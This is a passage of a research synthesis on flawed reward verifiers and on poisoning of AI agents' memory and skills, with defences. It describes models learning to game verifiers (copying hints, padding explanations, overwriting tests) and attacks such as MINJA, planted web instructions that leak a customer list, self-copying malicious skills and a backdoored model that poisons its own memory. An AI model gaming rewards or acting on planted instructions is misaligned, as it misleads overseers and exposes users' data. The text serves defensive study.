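The other test trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve output digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds, the share of test answers the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All three measures changed in the same directions in all five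 runs.

The researchers had taught the model to copy the hint before this training began, and more than half of its accepted answers were already wrong. Each run used only 320 answers, so the experiment shows how quickly training can amplify an existing error. It doesn't show how a model would come to make such an error in the first place.

Poisoned data could give a model a start in cheating. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first trained on examples of another model's work, 1.2% of which showed cheating by overwriting the test program. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to cheat, and their performance stalled.

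### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Many analyses treat a verifier's mistakes as random, so that they don't depend on what the answer contains. Suppose that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$. A correct answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so this difference sets the strength of the training signal. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, the signal has about 70% of its full strength. The model learns nothing when $J = 0$ and learns to give wrong answers when $J$ is negative.

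Random verifier errors can do surprisingly little harm. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* covers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the verifier reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. In a coding experiment with $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 under a correct verifier.

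A verifier's systematic mistakes depend on something in the answer, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared systematic and random mistakes on sums of decimal numbers by adding chosen errors to an exact verifier. Models trained with the exact verifier improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Random verifier errors and systematic rejections both mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to get past the language detector by adding repetitive words. Both models could then improve at arithmetic.

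Wrong answers did lasting harm when the verifier accepted them systematically. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the true sum. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers received the same reward and learning stalled.

Other verifiers in *Checking the Checkers* accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opener, the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and final accuracy was 64.3%. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model wrote fake code ending in an arbitrary number, and final accuracy was 0.6%. Under the exact verifier, it was 85.6%.

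Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what they call the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*.$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and $A_i^*$ measures how much better answer $i$ is than the other answers to the same question, according to the exact verifier. $C(t)$ is positive if the pattern tends to appear in right answers. Repeating the experiment with many three-token patterns gave four typical outcomes.

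| | Pattern common at the start | Pattern rare at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to appear in right answers | Plateau | Pattern spreads, then plateau |
| Tends to appear in wrong answers | Collapse | Pattern fades and does little harm |

A rare pattern in the top row becomes more common because training on correct answers also reinforces it, much like leakage in Moya and colleagues' formula.

The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how training would end. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true sum accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted them on both sides. But training with the one-sided verifier ended worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward taught the model to err in the accepted direction.

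Using the exact verifier on every tenth step was enough to prevent the plateaus, although learning was still delayed. Preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors, whereas Zhang studied errors in tests that developers actually use. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data, then trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Zhang based one copy's reward on the few original tests and the other's on the much larger extra set, and ran the comparison five times.

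The copy trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests did not detectably grow, even when training was extended to 800 steps. Results were similar for two other small models.

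Training included plenty of bad rewards. In 12–14% of the groups of answers where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests. Zhang's explanation is that training selected errors the models already made and taught them no new ones. Among programs that passed the weak tests, the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs at least as often as the trained models on most of the worst tasks. The 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different. An error that works on one task may give the model little to reuse on the next.

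The result covers only small models and short training. The main model did lose 1.6 points on new tasks whose own tests were weak, but most of that drop came from five tasks, and the other models didn't clearly show the same drop.

### One exact verifier with seven faults

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found more damage in a setting where they could compute every answer's true score. Their model cites features, such as the user's role, to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. The policy has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program can compute exactly which features matter in each case. The true score is high when an explanation cites those features and no others.

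They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against versions of it with seven kinds of fault. The model's true score on unseen policies started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, each comes from a separate run.

| How the verifier works | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
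| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.865 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 |
| Rewards relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

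The sufficiency check tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the faulty verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough.

The decision-only check failed in another way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

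The harmless faults changed the scores but mostly left the explanations in the right order. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. It was 21% for the sufficiency check and 3–5% for the verifier that confused similar features. In the main set of runs, selection error predicted the damage well after the researchers also accounted for steps with no training signal. At the same selection error, verifiers that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

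The size of the damage is much less certain. Compared with exact training, the sufficiency check lowered performance by about 0.22 in the main runs but by only 0.02–0.10 in ten replications with other software and settings. Performance fell in all ten, but some of the drops could be due to chance.

### Where the results conflict

Random verifier errors appeared to do little harm in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, but a 15% error rate left Arunkumar and colleagues' model worse than before training. Much of this difference comes from how the error rate is defined. Arunkumar and colleagues flipped each of ten features separately, so a 15% rate corrupted the verifier's reading of $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%, of the explanations. Their training was also short, so errors that only delayed learning would seem to have caused a lasting loss.

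The two groups also seem to disagree about prediction, but they use different measures. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome can't be predicted from an initial error rate, which is how often the verifier is wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues predict the kind of outcome from selection error, which measures whether the verifier's mistakes rank bad answers above good ones. A test before training can probably identify a dangerous verifier, but given the replications, I wouldn't trust it to predict how much harm will follow.

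Zhang's results with weak tests are harder to reconcile with the collapses. *Checking the Checkers* argues that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. This explanation fits the results, but partly with hindsight, because the usual way to learn whether a model can exploit an error is to train it. The explanation is also of limited reassurance about poisoning, since an attacker can supply examples of an error that the model would not have found.

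Attackers who write reference answers may not need an exploitable error. In another experiment in the synthesis, the reference answers included wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used a Qwen model. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, and one suggestion is that the test questions were already in the model's training data. Experiments on Qwen models may therefore make bad rewards look safer than they are.

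### Retraining on filtered output

Developers can also train a model on its own output without reinforcement learning. They generate examples, discard those that fail a check and train on the rest as ordinary data. Without the check, repeated rounds can steadily degrade the model, a decline researchers call model collapse.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show that a verifier can prevent model collapse. They trained an image generator on 500 MNIST digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own pictures. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but when one filtered the pictures, they became visually comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 images. This improvement was possible because the verifier had information that the 500 images lacked.

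In the long run, however, the model learns whatever the verifier believes. Yi and colleagues prove this for linear regression, and the simplest case shows why. Let the model's current estimate of some quantity be $\theta$, and let it generate data points $y$ by adding random noise to $\theta$. The verifier believes that the quantity is $\theta_c$ and accepts a point if

$$|y - \theta_c| \le w.$$

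The average of the accepted points becomes the new estimate. If $\theta$ is above $\theta_c$, the filter removes more high points than low ones, so the average moves down towards $\theta_c$.

Suppose that the true value is 1 and the model's estimate starts there, but the verifier treats 0 as the true value. With noise of standard deviation 1, $w = 2$ and plenty of data, the estimate falls to 0.72, 0.53 and 0.40 over the first three rounds and eventually approaches 0. With a looser filter, $w = 3$, the estimate falls only to 0.94 in the first round, but it still eventually approaches 0. Yi and colleagues likewise prove that the filter's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to.

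Early rounds can still help because a model trained on little data starts with large random errors, and filtering can reduce these faster than it adds bias. Later the gains level off, and they may reverse if the verifier is biased.

The drift can occur even when every point the verifier accepts follows its rule. An attacker who could shift the verifier's belief would shift this model by the same amount after enough rounds, without submitting any training data.

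### Hostile users as the filter

Users sometimes do the filtering by choosing which of a model's outputs to keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens when some of those choices are hostile. In experiments on CIFAR-10, honest choices led an image generator to produce more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred class. The comparison runs used hostile choices, made either at random or with a gradient-based attack.

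Mixing real images into the training data brought the generator's output closer to the real mix of classes, but a limited amount of real data failed to defend against the gradient-based attack. A large amount could pull the generator away from the attacker's choices, but it would also pull it away from those of honest users, because CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in its ten classes and so contains no information about which class users prefer.

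## How poisoned records enter and persist in an agent's memory and skills

An AI agent can learn from experience without changing its weights. It saves records of past tasks as text, searches them when a new task arrives, and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. Some agents also condense their records into general rules or into skills, which are reusable procedures written as instructions or code. To poison such an agent, an attacker has to get a record stored, make sure later searches find it, and have the model act on it.

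A planted memory outlasts an ordinary prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model reads and usually stops working when the conversation ends, as a threat analyst explains in O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*

### One record from start to finish

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, while researching a task, reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later, when a user asks about backups, the agent finds the note and sends the list.

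Products differ in what they check when an agent writes a note to memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked three kinds of agent in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Two stored every run, while the third, a shopping agent, stored only runs that satisfied the user.

A model then consolidates the stored records by merging or condensing them. It may drop the instruction as irrelevant or turn it into a standing rule. Any check at this step usually tests whether the lesson is useful, and that check can fail even without an attacker. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which skills curated by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

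At retrieval, the system typically turns the new request $q$ and each record $m$ into vectors and returns the $k$ records with the highest

$$\cos(E(q), E(m)).$$

Memory retrieval matches records by similarity of subject and ignores who supplied them. When the agent reuses a note taken from a web page, the note looks like the agent's own conclusion, and nothing in the wording identifies the page as its source.

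### Records induced by ordinary queries

Dong and colleagues' attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker wants the agent to answer other users' questions about one subject, such as patient A, with information about another, such as patient B. They ask normal questions about A but add a false claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent follows this claim in its reasoning, and the system stores the question and reasoning together. The attacker then repeats the process with progressively shorter versions of the claim, relying on the stored records to supply the omitted parts. The final records pair a normal-looking question with the wrong reasoning, so the agent is likely to retrieve them when a real user asks about A.

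| Task | Model | Attack queries that produced the wrong reasoning | Later victim queries that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General knowledge questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| General knowledge questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

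The shopping agent's check did not help, probably because the attacker was also the user whose satisfaction counted.

The memory started nearly empty, and in most tests the attacker sent 15 queries among 50 honest ones. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on eICU and in the shop. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also reports that existing legitimate memories greatly weakened such attacks on medical agents. A mature product with millions of records may be harder to poison than these tests suggest, unless few of its records concern the attacker's subject.

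Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also vulnerable. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested six current models on multiple-choice decisions, counting only questions that a model answered correctly both with no memory and with a clean one. Writing false content directly into memory changed 20.4% of these answers for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and 90.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the highest. Mixing fabricated records into the history from which the model formed its own memory changed 19.1% for Sonnet 5 and 78.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, again the lowest and highest rates. On a separate set of free-text questions, Sonnet 5's rates were 58.0% with false content written directly into memory and 25.2% with fabricated records in the history. These tests assume the attacker can already alter the memory or history, so they don't measure how easily an outsider could do so.

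### Planted records of success

Agents tend to imitate what worked before. Srivastava and He (2025) exploited this tendency in *MemoryGraft* with records that describe unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven good practice. They hid the records in a documentation file for a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent ran the file's code, which built a memory store.

The store held 100 good records and 10 poisoned ones, so 9% were poisoned. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were poisoned. The agent combined results from a search by shared words and a search by similarity of meaning, so a poisoned record needed to rank well in only one of them.

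Srivastava and He measured retrieval but not whether the agent then took the shortcuts. Their attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documentation, and an attacker with that much access could do worse than edit its memory.

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, tested how agents respond to malicious requests from other agents. Agents were more likely to comply when they had memories of past success and less likely when they had memories of failure. These memories had a larger effect than any warning label on the request.

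### Shared evidence that becomes a skill

Some systems collect records from many users and have a model, the evolver, write shared skills from them. An attacker who contributes a few records can then influence instructions that everyone's agents follow. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, list three conditions for success:

- Inclusion: the poisoned records get through any filter and reach the evolver.
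- Attribution: the evolver credits the attacker's behaviour as a reusable reason for success, or its absence as a reason for failure.
- Realisation: the behaviour survives summarising and merging and appears in the finished skill.

They tested this on a spreadsheet skill in SkillClaw, which pools sessions from many users. Three of the 30 records in each batch came from the attacker. The target behaviours were leaking data, deleting files, switching to another source of software packages and disabling security checks, and the tests used harmless stand-ins for each. Across six models acting as evolver, the target behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). The rate was lowest for GPT-5.4, at 70%, and reached 100% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen model.

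Repetition made the attack more likely to succeed. With 30 records in total, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials when one record was poisoned, in 21 when two were, and in all 25 when three were. Three poisoned records among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. The evolver is supposed to ignore one-off events and keep what recurs, and two matching records were often enough to count as recurring.

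Making the behaviour look like the reason the task succeeded mattered as much. When the records did this, the behaviour entered the skill in all 25 trials, compared with 8 of 25 when the attacker simply inserted it at one point in a record.

The attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%) on a second system, Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before merging the lessons. The behaviour that disabled security checks entered SkillClaw's skill 97.3% of the time but Trace2Skill's only 18.7%. Trace2Skill was learning from failed tasks in this test, and a security check is rarely a convincing explanation for a failed spreadsheet task.

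Chen and colleagues examined the skill file but did not test whether agents later followed it. They also left two optional quality checks in SkillClaw disabled. These checks might have rejected some of the poisoned skills, even though they don't consider who supplied a record.

### Surviving as memory changes

Agents discard and rewrite old memories, which could remove a planted record even if no one notices it. *Zombie Agents* tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, using instructions planted on a web page.

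In agents that keep only their most recent history, ordinary planted instructions disappeared once newer text filled the space. The *Zombie Agents* instructions also told the agent to keep returning to the attacker's page, and each visit added a fresh copy to the history. These instructions were still present after more than 20 rounds.

Other agents keep a searchable database. The attacker surrounded the instructions with text on many common subjects so that searches on unrelated tasks would also find them. After 300 rounds of tasks that led the agent to the attacker's page, a database of 3,000 entries held about 240 copies of the instructions, and about 23 of the top 50 search results were poisoned. Few real agents would visit one hostile page that often.

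Rewriting the stored history reduced the attack's success much more than forgetting did. With raw history in memory, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds. This fell to about 12% when the agent instead stored a written reflection on each session, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored a refined summary of the experience. Even 12% is a lot for an instruction that leaks data, but three defences that only changed the prompt left the success rate above 60%.

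These results seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' 91%, since an evolver also condenses its records. What the attacker wrote probably explains the difference. The *Zombie Agents* instructions were long and unrelated to the task, so a summary could easily leave them out. Chen and colleagues disguised theirs as the useful part of the record, which is what a summary keeps. Consolidation therefore filters out poison fairly well unless the poison is designed to survive it.

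### Copies that the agent writes itself

A coding agent may use a skill it finds in a library as a template for a new one. If the template contains malicious code, the agent may copy that code into the new skill, and can copy it again in later tasks. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted eight malicious skills among 232 good ones and gave six models 153 software tasks. They presented the malicious code as required infrastructure to encourage copying.

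The models wrote a new malicious skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, adding 31 to 64 to the eight the attacker had planted. The libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the attacker had put there. Nearly all the copies also ran and contacted the researchers' test server. Even without the encouragement to copy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the malicious code on 11.1% of tasks.

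The setup favoured copying, because the agent had to write a new tool for each task instead of calling an existing one. The 153 tasks also suited the planted skills. Over all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%.

Whether the infection lasts after someone removes the original skills depends on how many new copies each malicious skill produces. Wu and colleagues borrow a formula from epidemiology,

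$$\rho = c\,q\,\phi,$$

where $q$ is how often searches return the skill in one round of tasks, $c$ is the chance that the agent then copies it, and $\phi$ is the share of new copies that the library keeps. If searches return a skill six times per round, the agent copies it half the time and the library keeps half the copies, $\rho$ is 1.5 and the infection grows. With three searches per round, $\rho$ is 0.75 and it dies out.

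The researchers removed the planted skills after the first round and ran five more rounds. Three of the six models stayed infected. Qwen3-Coder-Next got worse, writing malicious skills on 68% of tasks in the last round. DeepSeek copied most readily at first, but its infection died out because its skills were too specific for later searches to find. The formula had predicted that DeepSeek's infection would spread. Wu and colleagues think the prediction failed because the copies competed for the same few searches, which the formula leaves out.

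### A model that poisons its own memory

The company that supplies the model can also be the attacker. In *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to hide markers in otherwise normal responses. The agent saves material from these responses in memory. When a later search brings the markers back into the prompt, they trigger a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour. The rate of harmful behaviour was below 5% with a fresh context and about 90% after memory had built up.

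The attacker does nothing after releasing the model, so there is no hostile user or web page to detect. A safety test that starts with an empty memory will miss the backdoor, so buyers would need to test the model again after it has accumulated its own memories. Having a different model rewrite the memories might remove the markers or preserve them.

### Incidents in deployed products

All the attacks above are demonstrations by researchers. The closest real incident is ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace for agents and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords. This account comes from an academic survey by Jiang and colleagues, not from the marketplace itself. Wu and colleagues cite an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 on offer, or about one in 630.

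In both cases the attackers published finished malicious skills. This shows that harmful skills already reach the kind of library from which a self-improving agent might copy, but neither case shows an attacker corrupting what a deployed agent had learned from its own experience. Memory poisoning was still mainly something people warned about in November 2026, when O'Flaherty reported a warning from the security company Forcepoint.

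### Defences and the attacks they answer

The table shows the main defences with measured results. The success rates come from different attacks and are not comparable between rows.

| Defence | Attack tested | Attack success without it | With it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels fixed at writing (Louck) | Web or tool content that leads to an action | Up to 68% under other defences | 0% | No loss on legitimate tasks |
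| Agreement between memories (Pan and colleagues) | Five kinds of memory poisoning, average | 58.8% | 50.6% | 2.4% of correct answers lost |
| Support from three separate users (Chen and colleagues) | Poisoned records from a single source | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | The one honest update tested passed |
| Instruction against copying "required" code (Wu and colleagues) | Planted coding skills | 20.3–41.8% | At most 1.8% | No significant loss in completed tasks |

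**Source labels.** The difficulty with labels is that an agent can wash them off by accident. If it summarises a hostile web page, the summary looks like its own work. Louck therefore ranks sources as untrusted, agent or trusted, and gives each new record the lowest label among the records it came from:

$$\text{label}(m) = \min\bigl(\text{label}(s_1), \ldots, \text{label}(s_n)\bigr).$$

An agent can make a payment, change a setting or send data based on an untrusted record only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that specific action. Repeated copies of the same false claim do not count as confirmation.

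This would have prevented the customer list from being leaked in Louck's example. It would help less against MINJA, which gives victims wrong answers, because Louck's guarantee covers only actions. The defense also depends on correct labels, and if a trusted tool were compromised, its records would still be labeled as trusted.

Srivastava and He suggest, but do not test, a simpler scheme in which the agent signs every record it creates and ignores unsigned ones. This should keep out records imported from a file, but not MINJA's, which the agent writes itself and would therefore sign.

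Labels that are only text in the prompt work only if the model follows them. In Han's tests, a strong warning that a message came from an untrusted source cut compliance with malicious requests by 56 to 61 points. The reduction was smaller when the attacker made the message look as if it came from the user.

**Agreement between memories.** A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to and discards memories whose reasoning departs from the consensus (*Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, 2026). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. Pan and colleagues found a much smaller effect with a version adapted to their benchmark and run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This version did nothing against false content written straight into memory, and most of its benefit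 was against attacks that change only the order in which the agent processes its records.

The method assumes that poisoned records are a minority of those retrieved. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method fails when an attacker floods the memory with consistent forgeries, which then become the consensus. Even a few poisoned records can make up a large share of those retrieved. Srivastava and He's 10 poisoned records, in a store of 110, supplied nearly half of the search results.

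**Inspecting the content.** Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could detect MINJA's queries. When given a description of the trick used on the hospital agent, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none in the shop. When asked more generally to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 in the shop but also flagged 34 of 50 honest MIMIC-III queries. Wu and colleagues found similar problems with detecting malicious skills. One classifier caught all eight planted skills but also flagged 47% of the good ones, and a code scanner's catch rate fell from 100% to 25% after the researchers changed one line.

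Such checks can add little overhead on ordinary traffic. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. Running all four together used only 4.5% more tokens, and none caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of a few points. One defence asked a model to judge each retrieved memory. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind review found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Most of the questions didn't depend on the missing memories, but other questions might.

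**Review before promotion.** Chen and colleagues' gate accepts a new skill only if at least three users in separate groups support it and no group supplies most of the evidence. It directly counters their own attack, but they tested it on only one attack family. An attacker with several convincing accounts could imitate independent support. Such a rule also delays useful lessons that only one user has had the chance to learn.

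Wu and colleagues propose keeping every skill the agent writes in quarantine until a curator signs it. Unsigned skills never appear in searches, so the agent can't find an unsigned copy and make more copies from it. A malicious skill can still do harm if the curator signs it. A person must also review each skill before the agent can reuse it, which gives up some of the speed that makes self-improvement attractive. Their other defence, the instruction in the table, needs no reviewer but relies on the model to follow it.

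**Expiry and rollback.** Deleting old records is weak protection by itself. A MINJA attacker can plant records just before the victim arrives, and the *Zombie Agents* instructions renewed themselves before they could expire. Rollback is more promising, and some products already log changes to memory so that an operator can reverse them. But undoing the original entry is not enough if the agent has since built on it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, removing the planted skills ended the infection in some models, but Qwen3 kept writing malicious skills on most of its tasks. To find every copy, the operator would have needed a record of which memories and skills the agent had read when it wrote each new one, because the agent had chosen the copies' names itself.

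## Correct items that teach the wrong lesson

Most of the poisoned items described so far contained something false or malicious, such as a wrong claim about a patient, code that steals data, or a bad answer that passed its tests. A perfect verifier would reject those items but accept clean-label poison, in which every item is correct.

### A shortcut that works once

Suppose an agent stores worked maths problems and condenses them into rules. A user submits a problem about a car that travels for one hour at 30 km/h and one hour at 60 km/h. The solution averages the two speeds to get an average speed of 45 km/h. This is correct, since the car covers 90 km in two hours. The agent stores the rule that an average speed is the average of the speeds.

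Later, someone asks about a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and then another 60 km at 60 km/h. It takes three hours to cover 120 km, so its average speed is 40 km/h, but the stored rule gives 45.

The shortcut works only when the car spends equal time at each speed. On those problems it gives the same answer as the right method, which divides total distance by total time, so storing more of them wouldn't reveal the flaw, but a single problem with unequal times would.

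*OEP* states the two properties that an attacker needs. Let $t$ be an unusual task and $s$ a solution to it that uses method $m$. The solution must pass an objective check $O$, and the method must rarely work elsewhere:

$$O(t,s)=\text{true}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{t'\sim D}\,[S(t',m)] < \epsilon.$$

Here $D$ is the ordinary mix of tasks, $S(t',m)$ is 1 if method $m$ solves task $t'$ and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. A verifier tests the condition on the left, but the damage depends on the one on the right, which concerns tasks that aren't in the record.

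A correct item may not teach the lesson the attacker intended, though. The agent could have learned from the car problem to divide distance by time. Attacks on image classifiers face the same difficulty. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to correctly labelled pictures. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) explains that a model can learn to classify these pictures by their natural features and ignore the trigger. Earlier researchers weakened the natural features so that the model would rely more on the trigger.

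### Threats that turn an exception into a rule

*OEP* uses threats to push the agent towards the wrong rule. The attacker, an ordinary user, submits ten cases, each with a description of a disaster that follows if the agent doesn't do things the attacker's way. The agent then writes rules from its history. The table shows accuracy on ordinary questions afterwards. GPT-5.4 ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and GPT-4o ran in a simpler one.

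| Model and subject | No memory | Normal learning | Learning under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, maths | 96.00% | 98.86% | 28.57% |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.71% | 93.14% | 69.43% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 82.57% | 91.43% | 40.29% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.29% | 87.14% | 42.86% |

In every row, the attacked agent did worse than an agent with no memory. On tasks that involved tools, the attack mostly made the agent do unnecessary work. In one example, the agent read about trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard and concluded that it must check the weather before every booking. The GPT-5.4 agent's average number of steps rose from 1.31 to 3.08, while its accuracy fell only from 100% to 96.49%.

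The attack's success depended largely on the threats. With GPT-4o on maths, the full attack succeeded on 59.14% of later questions, but the same cases without the threats succeeded on 14.57%. This reliance on threats makes *OEP* a less pure example of clean-label poisoning than its definition suggests, because the attacker invents the disaster and the agent's validator checks only that the threat is plausible. One of the published medical cases records a wrong diagnosis, which the attached threat then corrects, so a verifier with access to the right answer would have rejected that case.

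The attack worked best when the attacker's cases filled the batch the agent reflected on, and it had little effect when normal cases made up most of the batch. Filling a batch would be hard on a busy system that pools everyone's records before reviewing them. It would be much easier if the agent reviewed each user's session separately and then shared the resulting rules.

*OEP* suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the threatened consequences more faithfully, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o-mini was less vulnerable than four larger models, with an attack success rate of 30.57% on maths compared with 53–60%. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy than GPT-4o on maths but less on medicine, though the two models ran in different agents.

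A model that screened content for harmful, false or illogical material cut the success rates of four earlier attacks to below 15%, but *OEP* still succeeded 40.29% of the time. The attack still succeeded on 47.14% of maths questions when the agent kept the cases themselves instead of summarising them into rules.

### Successful runs that lose their conditions

The attacker in *SkillPoison* chooses a habit that is right under some conditions, finds genuine successful runs in which the habit mattered, and submits them to a system that turns records of runs into skills.

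One habit was renumbering the rows of a table after selecting some of them, which is right only when the user wants new row numbers rather than the original ones. The selected runs all came from tasks that called for renumbering, but the resulting skill applied it after filtering, grouping or selecting rows in general. With this skill, the agent failed a programming task that it could solve without the attack, because the expected output kept the original numbers.

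Another habit was treating two sentences as paraphrases if they contain the same words. This works for two ways of writing a date, but not for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The last habit was assuming that a sentence implies any fragment of it.

The table shows attack success rates on two skill-building systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. An attack counts as successful on a task if the agent solves the task without the attack but fails it with the attack, in the way expected from the habit.

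| Habit | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoSkill | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Trace2Skill | GPT-5.5, AutoSkill | GPT-5.5, Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence implies its fragments | 73.68% | 71.05% | 34.04% | 26.60% |
| Same words, same meaning | 17.86% | 95.71% | 52.30% | 17.24% |
| Renumber the rows | 30.56% | 36.64% | 40.30% | 23.81% |

The 95.71% in the paper's abstract is therefore its best result, not a typical one. The test for the fragment habit also included only cases where the habit gives the wrong answer, so it doesn't show how much damage the skill would do on an ordinary mix of sentences.

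*SkillPoison* presents its approach as a fix for the unreliability of earlier attacks. In a preliminary test of two such attacks, the skill-building systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts as unsafe and learned only part of the target behaviour in nine, while three attempts fully succeeded. One of the two attacks, by Chen and colleagues, failed in all 18 of its attempts, including nine on Trace2Skill, where they had reported 61.5% success. Differences in the target behaviour and the model could explain the gap.

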